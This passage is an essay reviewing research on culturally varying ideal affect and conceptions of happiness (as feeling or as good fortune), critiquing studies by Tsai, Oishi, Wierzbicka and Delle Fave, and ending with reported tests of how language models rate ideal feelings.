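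But the experimenters had asked participants to "choose the CD that will help you most in your role". Someone who dislikes surf music could sensibly pick it to get ready for a job that needs energy. The choice shows which feeling people consider useful for influencing others, and people may have wanted excitement in the card games for the same reason. That reason depends on having something to influence. If a welfare-learning system took over people's negotiating and persuading, it would remove one reason for wanting excitement, and a record of earlier choices would not show the change.

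### Storybooks, portraits and meditation classes

People also learn what to want from what they see and read. Best-selling storybooks for children in the United States contain more open, toothy smiles and more exciting activities than best-sellers in Taiwan. Publishers may simply print what parents already like, so Tsai and her colleagues gave preschool children in both places stories in which a character did things either excitingly or calmly. They report that the exciting story made children in both places more inclined towards exciting activities and more likely to see an excited smile as a happy one. The researchers measured these effects within the same session, so the results show that children's ideals can shift, but not how long a shift lasts.

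The result about smiles is relevant to the conception of happiness as well as to ideal affect, because the children were learning what a happy person looks like. A system that writes stories for children would shape the judgements it later learns from.

Adults also present themselves in line with local ideals. American leaders in government, business and universities are 6.25 times more likely than their Chinese counterparts to show excited smiles in their official photographs, according to Tsai. Stanford News (2016) reports that American candidates and executives showed more excited smiles than Taiwanese and Chinese ones whether they had won or lost, and whether they ranked high or low, which suggests that neither success nor the wish to look successful explains the difference.

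*Leaders' smiles reflect cultural differences in ideal affect* (Tsai, Ang and colleagues, 2016) compares legislators' smiles in 3,372 official photographs with students' answers about the feelings they valued, across ten nations. The researchers had collected the answers almost eight years before they coded the smiles. The more a nation's students valued excited states, the more its legislators showed excited smiles, and the same held for calm. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for democratisation, human development and income per head. But with only ten nations to compare, there is little data left after allowing for three other national differences.

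How the students actually felt did not predict the smiles. A system that estimated a country's happiness from its public faces would therefore measure how people there think they should feel. It would probably rate Americans as happier than Chinese people for this reason alone.

Deliberate practice can also change ideals. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned people who had never meditated to eight weeks of either Buddhist-inspired meditation or improvised theatre. Tsai reports that the meditators ended up wanting calm more than the theatre group did, but felt no calmer. They wanted excitement as much as before, so people can come to want more calm without wanting less excitement. The trial also supports the idea that meditation has helped to raise the value Americans place on calm. The result is a problem for a system that measures its success by how closely people's feelings match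 their ideals, because such a class could widen the gap without harming the participants.

### Doctors, lotions and rides

Outside the laboratory, people's choices follow their stated ideals to some extent. The more people value excited states, the more likely they are to choose stimulating lotions and teas over soothing ones, and to run instead of walk. Tsai, in *Dynamics of ideal affect*, adds that they give higher ratings to doctors who promote an energetic life than to doctors who promote a relaxed one. European Americans respond more favourably than Hong Kong Chinese to doctors who promote an energetic life. Most of this evidence is correlational, so a third factor, such as good health, could lead people both to value excitement and to choose the energetic doctor.

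People may also enjoy an activity more when it matches their ideal affect. In correlational and experimental studies, Chim and colleagues found that people who placed more value on calm enjoyed gentle exercise more than hard exercise, and a sky lift more than a free-fall ride. An earlier study of amusement park rides in Hong Kong suggested a limit to this. According to Tsai, ideal affect was more closely linked to how people expected to feel on a ride, and how they remembered feeling, than to what they reported while riding.

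This distinction matters for a system that learns from behaviour. People book a holiday based on what they expect and review it based on what they remember, and if the earlier study is right, their ideals influence both. Bookings and reviews would then agree with each other and with the questionnaires, but all three could still poorly reflect how the holiday felt.

Ideals can also reduce enjoyment. The psychologist Iris Mauss and her colleagues encouraged some people to value extreme happiness and then showed them a film clip that was only moderately cheerful. Tsai reports that these participants felt less pleasure than a control group.

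### Sharing money with a smile

Some evidence about behaviour comes from economic games played with real or apparent strangers. In a dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. The World Economic Forum's *This is the best way to find acceptance in any kind of group* (2017) describes a version in which players saw recipients who differed in expression, race and sex. European Americans gave more to recipients with open, toothy smiles, while Korean students gave more to those with closed, calm ones. Each group also rated the faces it favoured as more trustworthy. Whether the recipient shared the player's race or sex made little difference.

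In a trust game, the money a player hands over usually grows, and the partner then decides how much to send back, so giving partly depends on trust in the partner. *Cultural variation in the smiles we trust* (Cachia, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) reports four such studies, run between 2019 and 2022 with 429 European Americans and 413 Taiwanese. Players met each partner once and saw an excited smile, a calm smile or a neutral face. They also learned about the partner's reputation, which concerned trustworthiness, competence, past repayments or emotional stability, depending on the study.

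When reputations were ambiguous (for instance, when half of previous players had vouched for the partner), both groups invested more in partners whose smiles matched their own culture's ideal. When reputations were clearly good or clearly bad, European Americans invested equally whatever the partner's expression, while Taiwanese players invested equally in calm and neutral partners but still gave the least to excited ones, even those with excellent reputations.

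The two groups therefore seem to use smiles differently. European Americans appear to treat a smile as a clue to character and stop relying on it once they have better information. For the Taiwanese, an excited smile remained a drawback even after they knew the partner was reliable, perhaps because they felt that a broad grin at a stranger was out of place. Their apparent preference for calm partners may be mostly a dislike of excited ones, since calm faces did no better than neutral ones when reputations were clear.

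Brain-imaging studies show a similar asymmetry. In *Neural Evidence for Cultural Variation in Emotion*, Blevins and Tsai describe a study in which European American and Chinese students looked at smiling faces while a scanner recorded activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards. European Americans responded about equally to excited and calm smiles, while Chinese students responded less to excited ones. In a later study, 26 European Americans showed more of this activity than 27 Chinese participants when they saw excited smiles, but the groups did not differ when they won money. With samples this small, the size of any difference is very uncertain. Recruitment was also a problem, because the Chinese students who agreed to be scanned in some early studies valued excitement as much as the Americans did.

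### Saying calm and choosing excitement

In the pooled surveys, European Americans ranked calm states clearly above excited ones, but their behaviour doesn't show this preference, and under some conditions it shows the opposite. The table compares the main results.

| Evidence | European Americans | East Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled questionnaires | Want calm more than excitement | Want calm more than excitement |
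| Choice of music disc | Slightly favoured the exciting disc | Hong Kong Chinese favoured the calm disc |
| Dictator game | Gave more to excited smiles | Koreans gave more to calm smiles |
| Trust game, unclear reputation | Favoured excited smiles | Taiwanese favoured calm smiles |
| Trust game, clear reputation | Gave equally to all | Taiwanese gave least to excited smiles |

A change in Americans' preferences since the older experiments does not fully explain the mismatch. The trust games took place between 2019 and 2022, near the end of the period that the pooled surveys cover. There were also signs of the mismatch much earlier. In the 2007 survey by Tsai and colleagues, European Americans rated calm above excitement, by 4.07 to 3.73 on the five-point scale, yet those in the disc experiment leaned slightly towards the exciting disc.

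Part of the explanation must be that the questions differ. A person can long for a peaceful week and still prefer to deal with a lively stranger. An American may also take a closed smile for reserve or politeness rather than serenity. Blevins and Tsai report that even Hong Kong Chinese rated people with toothy smiles as friendlier than people with closed ones, though the difference was larger among European Americans. We look for friendliness in others, even if we may mainly want calm for ourselves.

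A system that learned from the questionnaires would therefore conclude that both groups put calm first, and would treat them much alike. A system that learned from the money games would treat them quite differently, because it would conclude that European Americans are either drawn to excitement or indifferent to it, and that East Asians avoid it. I expect the questionnaires to be the better guide to how people want to feel, because the games mostly measure what players believe about a partner.

 

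Choices have a further weakness, which the 2007 disc experiment illustrates. Suppose that two cultures have exactly the same tastes. In both, people who are about to follow instructions choose exciting music half of the time, and people who are about to give them choose it 78 per cent of the time. If r is the share of occasions on which people are in the instructing role, the share of exciting choices is

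0.78r + 0.5(1 − r).

People choose exciting music on about 70 per cent of occasions in a culture where r is 0.7, and on about 58 per cent where r is 0.3. A system that recorded the choices without the roles would infer a difference in taste. Tsai and colleagues suggest that cultural gaps in ideal affect may arise from differences in how often daily life puts people in a position to influence others. Inferring a difference in taste would do little harm while the roles stayed the same, but the system would be wrong about anyone whose role changed. AI systems trained on users' ratings have the same problem if a person rates a brisk tone highly at work and a soothing one at home.

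Stated ideals have the opposite weakness, because they don't force a trade-off. A respondent can ask for a great deal of both calm and excitement, whereas someone picking a disc, a doctor or a holiday has to choose one over the other.

Data on depression might help decide between the evidence from people's choices and the evidence from recent rankings. According to Tsai, the original 2006 research found that European Americans who fell further short of the excitement they wanted reported more depression, while among Hong Kong Chinese, depression was associated with falling short of the calm they wanted. This fits the choices better than it fits the recent rankings. But depression dulls people's feelings, so it may cause the shortfall. The data also predate much of the rise in Americans' wish for calm.

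### Whose choices these are

Tsai is an author of nearly all the studies described here, the main exception being the film-clip experiment by Mauss and her colleagues. The meta-analysis used other teams' data, but it covered only questionnaires, so it doesn't show whether other researchers would get the same results with the card games, storybooks or trust games. The card-game results most need independent replication because their samples were small and their p-values borderline.

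Most participants were students, and the card games included only women. Students at leading universities in California and Hong Kong may resemble one another more than their compatriots do, so relying on them could hide cultural differences as easily as exaggerate them. Nearly all the comparisons were between North Americans and East Asians, so we can't tell from this evidence whether people in Lagos or Lima would choose as either group does.

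The few comparisons within the West suggest that the familiar contrast between East and West leaves a good deal out. European Americans want to avoid unpleasant feelings more than Germans do, and Tsai reports that this difference extends to how people comfort the bereaved. North American sympathy cards use more positive words and show more living things, such as flowers in bloom, while German cards use more negative words and more often show shrivelled leaves. A system that learned to console people from North American cards might well strike a grieving German as unwilling to acknowledge the death.

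## Dictionaries, speeches and everyday definitions of happiness

The questionnaires and experiments on ideal affect treat happiness as a feeling. Word histories, dictionaries, political speeches and people's own definitions of happiness provide evidence that many people have understood it differently.

### Words that also mean luck

Translators usually render the ancient Greek *eudaimonia* as "happiness". The word joins *eu*, good, to *daimon*, a god or spirit. In the 2004 *Dædalus* issue *on happiness*, the historian Darrin McMahon explains that early Greeks believed the gods worked through such spirits, so a person with a good one was lucky and enjoyed divine favour. Someone with a bad spirit was *kakodaimon*, or unhappy. In this view, people could not control the spirits and so could not control their happiness.

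Other languages also connect happiness with good fortune. *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (Oishi, Graham and colleagues, 2013) cites the *Classic of Rites*, a Chinese text from between the fifth and first centuries BC, in which *fu* means fortunate, lucky and free of obstacles. A Norwegian dictionary defines *lykke* first as destiny, then luck, then good living conditions, and only fourth as a deep and lasting feeling of enjoyment. Persian *xoshbaxti* joins *xosh*, pleasant, to *baxt*, fate. English "happiness" comes from the Old Norse *happ*, chance, which also survives in "perhaps" and "mishap".

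McMahon's claim that the modern word for happiness is related to a word for luck in every Indo-European language is probably too sweeping. He derives the Italian *felicità* and the Spanish *felicidad* from the Latin *felix*, which he translates as lucky, but *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues, 2016) traces the same family of words to a root that refers to growth, fertility and prosperity.

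A word's origin is also a poor guide to what its speakers mean today. *Conceptualisations of xoshbaxti (‘happiness / prosperity’) and baxt (‘fate / luck’) in Persian* (2019) traces *baxt* back to Bhaga, a god who dispensed fortune. It also examines present-day dictionaries, weblogs and a word-association task, and finds that modern speakers largely connect *xoshbaxti* with a good married life. A good marriage is a favourable circumstance, so the word still fits the fortune reading, but hardly anyone who uses it is thinking of a god. Favourable circumstances also need not come from luck, since a couple may have a good marriage because they worked hard at it.

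### What Priam lost

The story of Priam, the king of Troy in Greek legend, illustrates the view of happiness as good fortune. Priam lived virtuously all his life and then lost his position, wealth, family and friends in a war. According to Oishi and colleagues, who follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Plato would have called this a happy life and Aristotle would not, because Priam lacked luck. Aristotle thought happiness was a whole life of acting well and in accordance with reason, but that it also needed "good things from outside", since people without resources can do few fine things.

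On the feeling reading, the fall of Troy made Priam unhappy by making him grieve, so a drug that removed the grief would have restored his happiness even though his sons were still dead. On the fortune reading, the losses themselves ended his happiness, and no change of mood could restore it. The fortune reading also makes happiness depend on later events. McMahon quotes the Athenian lawgiver Solon, who advised people to call no man happy until he was dead, because his luck might still turn. If a man truthfully says he feels happy this morning, nothing that happens later can make him wrong, but a judgement of Solon's kind stays provisional until he dies.

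Aristotle did not think happiness was only a matter of luck, since he would not have called a lucky man happy if the man never used his reason well. The Stoics tried to exclude luck from happiness altogether. Cicero argued that a good man could be happy even while being tortured on the rack, without claiming that the torture would be pleasant. McMahon argues that most classical philosophers thought happiness depended on virtue and was not a feeling. Whether happiness is under our control is therefore a separate question from whether it is a feeling, and the Stoics thought it was under our control but not a feeling.

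McMahon's history of how happiness became something people pursue includes both changes. Augustine, writing in the late fourth and early fifth centuries, thought that original sin made perfect happiness impossible before death. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas allowed that people could cultivate an imperfect happiness on earth. Some Protestants later took joy in this life as a hopeful sign of God's grace. In 1689, the English philosopher John Locke treated happiness as both a feeling and something to pursue. His *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* uses the phrase "the pursuit of happiness" four times in one chapter and defines happiness in its full extent as the greatest pleasure we are capable of.

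By 1776, when the American Declaration of Independence listed the pursuit of happiness as a right, many educated people expected institutions to promote happiness. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration, called virtue the foundation of happiness, so he probably meant something other than the pursuit of pleasant feelings. McMahon's sources are mostly philosophers, preachers and statesmen, whose arguments may have had little to do with how other people used the word.

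### Thirty dictionaries

Oishi and colleagues, a group of psychologists, asked collaborators in 30 nations to choose the word or words closest to "happiness", copy the entry from their country's most authoritative dictionary, and translate it into English. Two research assistants scored each translation 3 if luck or good fortune was the primary definition, 2 if it was the second, 1 if it came lower down and 0 if it did not appear. They counted favourable life circumstances as good fortune. The two assistants' scores correlated at 0.80, and the average score was about 1.5.

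Luck or fortune appeared in the dictionary entries of 24 of the 30 nations. It was absent in the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya. Oishi and colleagues calculated that a result this lopsided had a 0.0014 probability of arising by chance. Their calculation assumes that each entry had an even chance of mentioning luck, and there is no particular reason to expect that, so the plain count is more informative. The 30 nations are also not 30 independent pieces of evidence, because three of them supplied entries in Portuguese, four in Spanish, two in French and two in Chinese.

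Oishi and colleagues had expected luck to be a larger part of definitions of happiness in collectivist and poorer nations, and in those with more infectious disease or harsher climates. But the luck score was unrelated to income per head (r = 0.13), individualism (r = 0.12), the historical prevalence of disease (r = −0.29) and the number of foreign-born immigrants (r = −0.07). It was higher in nations farther from the equator (r = 0.36), and they suggest that luck became central to happiness where food and shelter were hard to obtain. People in nations with higher luck scores reported less happiness in a 2008 Gallup survey (r = −0.41).

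The p-values for these two results were 0.049 and 0.029, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. But the researchers tested six correlations. If none of the six relationships existed and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.008 here. Neither result comes close to meeting it, so the link with the equator could easily be due to chance.

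The lack of a clear link with individualism is uncertain too. Only 25 of the nations had an individualism score, so a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value between about −0.29 and 0.50. Still, the dictionaries don't support the idea that defining happiness as good fortune is specific to collectivist Eastern countries. That definition appears in the entries for Germany, France, Norway and Australia as well as Japan and Korea.

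### Which word and which dictionary

The collaborators had to decide which word in their language means "happiness", and the result sometimes depended on that decision. The first collaborator for Brazil chose *alegria* and *alegre*, whose entries don't mention luck. A second proposed *felicidade*, whose entry includes luck and good fortune. Oishi and colleagues averaged the scores for all three words. Without the second opinion, Brazil would presumably have been counted among the countries whose definitions don't include luck. They obtained second opinions for only 17 nations. For the 16 besides Brazil, the second collaborator named the same words as the first, which is reassuring, but the choices for the remaining nations rest on one person's judgement.

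Translation could also change the result. The collaborators for China and Singapore used dictionaries with the same title, possibly in different editions. The version from China defines *kuaile* as "excited" or "relaxing", while the one from Singapore defines it as "feeling fortunate or satisfied". Research assistants who read only the English would have found a reference to fortune only in the Singapore definition.

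The dictionaries varied in age and quality. The one for Pakistan dates from 1895. The Indian entry comes from a website and is a list of near-synonyms such as "bliss" and "glee". The Guatemalan entry mentions luck and the Spanish one does not, which Oishi and colleagues attribute to local history and culture. But the Guatemalan entry comes from a dictionary by Larousse, a French publisher, while those for Spain and Ecuador come from the Royal Spanish Academy, so the difference may be due to the publishers.

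Delle Fave and colleagues collected a second set of entries for their own study, which appears in *Appendix A. Dictionary definitions of happiness across countries*. The table compares the two sets for four countries.

| Country | Entry that Oishi and colleagues used | Entry in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Destiny and luck come before feeling | Destiny and luck come before feeling |
| Italy | *Felice* can mean "lucky" | *Felicità* has no luck sense |
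| United States | No luck sense | Good fortune, marked "obsolete" |
| India | No luck sense in Hindi | No luck sense in Hindi, but "being fortunate" in Tamil |

Oishi (2018), in *Culture and Subjective Well-Being*, lists Kenya among the 24 nations whose dictionaries include luck in the definition of happiness, where the original study listed South Africa. This is probably a slip, because the Swahili entry mentions only joy, enjoyment and satisfaction.

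The broad finding that dictionaries often connect happiness with good fortune would hold despite several such errors. Individual countries' scores, and correlations based on them, are much less reliable. If a welfare-learning system used national dictionaries to decide which conception of happiness each population held, its conclusions would depend on all these arbitrary choices.

### How Americans stopped calling good luck happiness

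Oishi and colleagues then looked for when "happiness" stopped meaning luck in American English. They first compared editions of Webster's unabridged dictionary from 1850 to 1961. Every edition lists good luck or good fortune under "happiness", but in 1961 the editors marked this sense as archaic.

The researchers conclude that the American concept of happiness originally resembled the German and Japanese ones, and was gradually replaced by the idea of happiness as something to pursue. The dictionary entries fit this account less well than the researchers suggest. The 1850 edition lists "agreeable sensations" first and luck second. Luck moved to first place only in 1894, and two versions from 1936 list the senses in different orders. The first sense listed is also not necessarily the most common, because the 1961 editors put luck first even while calling that sense archaic. This weakens the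 scoring in the study of 30 nations too, which gave the most points to whichever sense came first. Americans already used the word for a feeling in 1850, and the luck sense fell out of use over the next century.

To date the change more closely, the researchers studied American presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2010. Two people who did not know the hypotheses read every sentence containing "happy" or "happiness" and judged how far it referred to good luck or fortune. Earlier presidents used the words in this sense more often than later ones (r = −0.37 with the year), and the use dropped steeply around 1920, between Woodrow Wilson and Warren Harding. The president's political leanings made no difference.

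In 1812 James Madison used "happy" to describe economic conditions when he attributed the "happy condition of our country" to easy subsistence and high wages. In 2003 George W. Bush used it to describe an attitude when he spoke of older people who were "happy with the current Medicare system", the public health insurance for the elderly. Among presidents of the preceding thirty years, only Ronald Reagan clearly used the word in Madison's sense, when he spoke of making America "happy and prosperous at home".

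The counts are less conclusive than the examples because presidents came to use the two words less often overall. John Tyler, in the 1840s, used them 8.75 times per address and George W. Bush 0.38 times, and the total fell with time somewhat more steadily (r = −0.47) than the luck sense did. Judging from the averages that Oishi and colleagues give, about 70 per cent of all uses over the whole period carried the luck sense. That sense could have nearly vanished from the addresses because presidents talked less about happiness, even if its share of uses had stayed the same. The researchers adjusted for the length of each address, but not for how often the president used the words overall.

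Their last source was Google's collection of digitised American books from 1800 to 2008. Before 1920 the phrase "happy nation" appeared 2.82 times as often as "happy person". After 1920 "happy person" was more than five times as common as "happy nation". The timing matches the date from the speeches, but the two phrases differ in whom they describe, and "happy person" could still mean a lucky person. The researchers acknowledge that the distinction between private and collective happiness differs from the one between feelings and external conditions. They rely on the speeches to connect the two, because presidents tended to use "happy" to mean lucky when speaking of the nation and to describe a feeling when speaking of individuals.

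To explain why the change might have come around 1920, Oishi and colleagues describe a decade in which most Americans lived in towns for the first time, car ownership spread and advertisers began to appeal to customers' emotions. They also suggest that as the country grew richer, people felt more in control of their lives and the old sense came to look obsolete. The luck sense did become rarer in the speeches as income per head rose, but income and the calendar year correlate at 0.99, so anything else that changed steadily over those two centuries would fit equally well. Their own comparison of 30 nations is evidence against the wealth explanation, because definitions of happiness as luck are no rarer in richer countries today.

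American usage may still be changing. Oishi and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Mogilner, Kamvar and Aaker in which younger Americans tended to use "happiness" together with excitement, and older Americans with peaceful feelings. That does not necessarily mean that older people want more calm, since the wish for calm did not change with age among European Americans in the pooled questionnaires of Tsai and colleagues.

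Such changes in meaning make it harder for a system to learn from written records. A large collection of American books contains "happy" in both Madison's sense and Bush's, usually without explaining which the writer meant. A system that read the older passages as reports of feeling would conclude that early Americans felt delighted when wages were high.

### Translating "happy"

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *'Happiness' in cross-linguistic and cross-cultural perspective* (2004) that words dictionaries treat as equivalents can differ in strength, even among present-day speakers. Her essay appeared in the same issue of Dædalus as McMahon's.

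An English speaker can say "I'll be quite happy to do it" about a small favour. A French speaker would not use *heureux* here, but would say that he would do it gladly or that it was no trouble. According to Wierzbicka, *heureux*, the German *glücklich* and the Russian *schastlivyj* refer to exceptional states, whereas English "happy" has weakened to about halfway between "happiness" and "okay". The Polish poet Stanisław Barańczak, who emigrated to America, observed that the Polish word for "happy" applies mainly to rare bliss, or to complete satisfaction with serious things such as love and the meaning of life.

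Wierzbicka describes the difference between "happiness" and "happy" using a small set of simple concepts that she believes all languages share. Someone in a state of happiness thinks, roughly, that some very good things have happened and that he cannot want anything else now. Someone who is merely happy thinks that some good things have happened and that he does not want anything else now. On her account, the French *heureux* and the German *glücklich* have kept the stronger meaning.

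If Wierzbicka is right, surveys comparing happiness between nations have a serious problem. In one comparison, 31 per cent of Americans said they were "very happy", and 14 per cent of Germans said they were *sehr glücklich*. Some of that gap could arise because the Germans were answering a more demanding question. Wierzbicka returned to the dispute over such statistics in *Whatʼs wrong with "happiness studies"?* (2011).

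The political scientist Ronald Inglehart defended the surveys by pointing out that the Swiss report more satisfaction than the Germans, French and Italians whose languages they share, so language cannot account for all national differences. Wierzbicka accepts this, but answers that comparing two groups of French speakers cannot show whether language contributes to the gap between the French and the Americans. The economist Richard Layard also defended the surveys, citing an experiment in which Chinese students answered the happiness question in both Chinese and English and reported almost the same average happiness each time. Wierzbicka replies that Chinese has two basic words in this area, *xi* for a sudden festive joy and *le* for an enjoyment that people can bring about themselves, and that neither means the same as "happiness".

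Her reply shows that the words differ, but it doesn't explain why the averages agreed. The students' answers are evidence against a large effect of wording, at least between Chinese and English among people who can answer in either language. She also overstates some points of grammar. She holds that *heureux* does not allow degrees, so one cannot ask in French how happy people are, but *très heureux*, "very happy", is ordinary French. These objections don't refute her more modest claim that the threshold for using the word is higher in some languages than in English.

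Customs about expressing feeling add to the difficulty. Wierzbicka quotes the writer Eva Hoffman, who left Poland for North America at thirteen. Hoffman's Polish classmates filled her farewell book with melancholy verses about life as a vale of tears. Two years later, teenagers she had met on a bus trip wrote in a similar book that she should keep cheerful. Hoffman recalls that the Polish children enjoyed the sadness because it let them feel the gravity of life. A system that measured mood from the wording of the two books would badly misjudge the Polish children.

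Wierzbicka's argument is mainly about how strong and rare a state must be before people call it happiness, which is a separate question from luck. Oishi and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that rare conditions need luck to occur. That is plausible, but bliss can be rare and still be a feeling. A German who reserves *glücklich* for the best days of his life may still define happiness as a feeling, but by a very demanding standard.

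### Asking people what happiness is

Delle Fave and colleagues asked 2,799 adults aged 30 to 60 in cities in twelve countries, "What is happiness for you?" The countries were Argentina, Brazil, Croatia, Hungary, India, Italy, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, South Africa and the United States, with separate samples from northern and southern India. Each sample had about 216 people, equally divided by sex, age group and education level. Participants answered in their own words and in the local language. The researchers split the answers into 7,551 separate definitions, keeping at most six per person, and sorted them into categories. Forty-eight people said that happiness does not exist.

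Luck or fortune appeared in 13 of the 7,551 definitions of happiness, or 0.17 per cent. The sample included Norway, Portugal, Brazil and Croatia, whose dictionaries all give luck, chance or favourable circumstances as a meaning of the word for happiness.

About 42 per cent of the definitions described a psychological state. The most frequent of these, at almost 30 per cent, was what Delle Fave and colleagues call inner harmony, which includes inner peace, balance and contentment. It ranked first among psychological definitions everywhere except Croatia, where satisfaction did. Among the Americans who gave a psychological definition, 42 per cent mentioned harmony and 20 per cent positive emotions such as joy and enthusiasm. Most of what people call harmony would count as calm, so these answers are consistent with the questionnaires in which European Americans, like East Asians, ranked calm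 above excitement. People from more individualistic countries were slightly more likely to mention harmony, contrary to the familiar idea that it is an especially Asian ideal, although national cultural scores explained less than 3 per cent of the variation.

The remaining 58 per cent of definitions concerned the circumstances of life, above all family and other relationships, followed by health, daily life, standard of living and work. Hardly anybody defined happiness as luck, but a thriving family and good health are favourable external conditions, which are part of happiness when it is understood as good fortune. About a quarter of the definitions concerning family mentioned the well-being of family members, such as children who were healthy and growing up well.

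Someone who answers "my children's health" may mean that her children's health makes her feel happy, in which case she could still hold the feeling reading, or that being happy consists in having healthy children. Delle Fave and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for confusing "what is happiness?" with "what makes you happy?", but participants can confuse the two themselves, and nobody asked them a follow-up question. The share of answers that express the fortune reading therefore lies between 0.17 and 58 per cent. The upper figure is too high, because it includes answers such as religious faith and sharing experiences with friends. A researcher could narrow the range by asking whether a mother whose children were thriving, but who took no pleasure in it, would be happy.

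The categories also hide differences that Wierzbicka would consider important. Among those who mentioned harmony, 70 per cent of Norwegians but only 8 per cent of southern Indians spoke of balance. Southern Indians mostly spoke of contentment (59 per cent), and Italians of inner peace (60 per cent). Calling all of these "inner harmony" makes the twelve countries look more alike than their words do. Researchers have to translate and group answers to compare them, but Wierzbicka's argument implies that meaning is lost when they do.

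Delle Fave and colleagues suggest that the history of a language's word for happiness may influence how people define it. People in countries with Germanic languages gave more definitions based on life circumstances than people in countries with Romance languages, which the researchers connect with the sense of luck in English "hap" and Norwegian *lykke*. But 85 per cent of New Zealanders gave at least one psychological definition, against 54 per cent of Americans, though both answered in the same language. Countries that share a language can evidently differ as much as the two language groups do.

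Local researchers recruited a convenience sample through personal contacts and in public places. All the participants lived in towns, and none were from East Asia, Germany, France or Russia. The answers therefore do not show whether people in Japan or Germany, whose dictionaries list luck first, think of luck when they speak of happiness.

### What people believe and what they value

A dictionary sense is weak evidence about what speakers now value. English "fortune" means both luck and wealth, but English speakers don't think that all wealth comes by chance. A German who uses one word, *Glück*, for winning a raffle and for a good life may also distinguish the two. Webster's marked the luck sense of "happiness" as archaic only some forty years after presidents had largely stopped using it. A person may also define happiness as good fortune without thinking it the most important thing to have.

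People's beliefs about happiness are better evidence. Oishi reports in his review that some Koreans think each person has a fixed amount of happiness, much like a fixed amount of luck, so a happy day uses up some of it. Mohsen Joshanloo and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "disasters often follow good fortune", and Hong Kong Chinese agreed far more than Brazilians or New Zealanders did. Brazilian and New Zealand dictionaries also connect happiness with good fortune, so finding that sense in a country's dictionaries does not predict whether people there fear that disaster will follow happiness.

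Beliefs like these affect what people would want a welfare-learning system to do, whichever word they use for happiness. A woman in Seoul who believes that happiness today leaves less for tomorrow may welcome a modest amount but be alarmed by a great deal. She might be mistaken about how happiness works, and the system could tell her so. But her ratings of ordinary days would not reveal her belief, because on those days nobody had offered her more happiness than she thought safe.

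## What tests of AI systems show

People already ask chatbots how to calm down before an exam or whether to take an exciting job abroad, and the replies presuppose some idea of a good life. Today's language models, which learn to generate text from enormous amounts of it, therefore give an early view of the ideas of a good life that a welfare-learning system might absorb without anyone choosing them.

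Only one study seems to have given models a questionnaire on ideal affect. No published work appears to ask models to define happiness in several languages, or to measure whether they steer users towards calm or excitement. Researchers have done much more work on related questions, such as whether models recognise other cultures' emotions and whose values their answers resemble.

### Asking models how they would like to feel

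Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology to American and Chinese models, in English and in Chinese. In the task on ideal affect, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 each to imagine being a person and rate how often it would want to have each of 39 feelings in an ideal week. They ran every combination of model and language 100 times.

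A language model's ratings show which answers its training has made likely, even if it has no typical week to describe. They matter because the same training shapes its advice. The table compares the two models' averages with those for all the people in the pooled surveys of Tsai and colleagues.

| Ratings of ideal affect, out of 5 | Excited states | Calm states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, English prompts | 4.52 | 4.93 | 0.41 |
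| Both models, Chinese prompts | 4.12 | 4.72 | 0.60 |
| People in the pooled surveys | 3.54 | 3.95 | 0.41 |

Like people, the models scored calm above excitement, but they gave both higher scores than people did. This comparison is rough because the word lists differ. When ERNIE answered in English, all 100 runs gave calm states the maximum score of 5.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models don't reproduce human cultural differences, partly because English prompts raised the ratings for calm as well as for excitement. They had expected Chinese prompts to raise calm, based on the 2006 study. In the pooled surveys, however, European Americans wanted both feelings more than East Asians did, so the English prompts moved the answers in the same direction as the newer human data. This may be a coincidence, since Hu and colleagues think English prompts draw out more emotional language of every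 kind.

A model's country of origin did not reliably predict its answers. GPT-4o's average rating for excited states was 4.00 and ERNIE's was 4.65. The average for calm was about 4.83 across both models and both languages. ERNIE's average for calm was higher than GPT-4o's and could not exceed 5, so GPT-4o's must have been at least 4.65. GPT-4o, the American model, therefore rated calm at least 0.65 points above excitement, compared with at most 0.35 for ERNIE, although ERNIE's ratings for calm had almost no room to rise.

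Hu and colleagues report a d of 1.85 for the difference in excitement between the models, compared with 0.32 between European Americans and East Asians. The models' d is larger partly because d divides a difference by the variation within groups, and repeated runs of one model vary much less than people do. Among people, whose ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, the models' gap of 0.65 points would give a d of about 0.9.

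Hu and colleagues suggest that a model's answers favor as much as possible of every pleasant feeling because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. They suggest that this training makes the assistant relentlessly positive. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, which would have required giving the questionnaire to the same model before and after that training. They also used only one wording per task.

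Hu and colleagues scored only excited and calm states, so the study can't show whether the models' answers allow for unpleasant feelings, where the human groups differed most, or whether the models tend to treat happiness as a feeling or as good fortune. One task asked the open question "What is your ideal state?", which a model could have answered with a good marriage or a paid-off house, but the researchers counted only the emotional words in the answers. GPT-4o used words for excited states 0.06 times per answer and ERNIE 1.88 times.

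Pictures showed the opposite pattern from the written answers. When researchers asked image generators to draw themselves achieving an important goal, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced 113 excited scenes and 2 calm ones, while Baidu's iRAG-1.0 produced 79 excited and 41 calm. This matches the familiar contrast between Americans and East Asians. Different programs wrote the answers and drew the pictures, so one company's products can lean different ways. Two other AI models classified the pictures, and the researchers did not check those classifications against human ones.

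### Whose emotional norms

A model that learned emotional norms mainly from English text might carry them into other languages. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) tested older models for this. A model represents a phrase as a long list of numbers, and phrases with similar uses get similar lists. The researchers measured the distances between phrases such as "I feel joy" for 271 emotions in four languages, and checked whether the pattern of distances was the same in each language.

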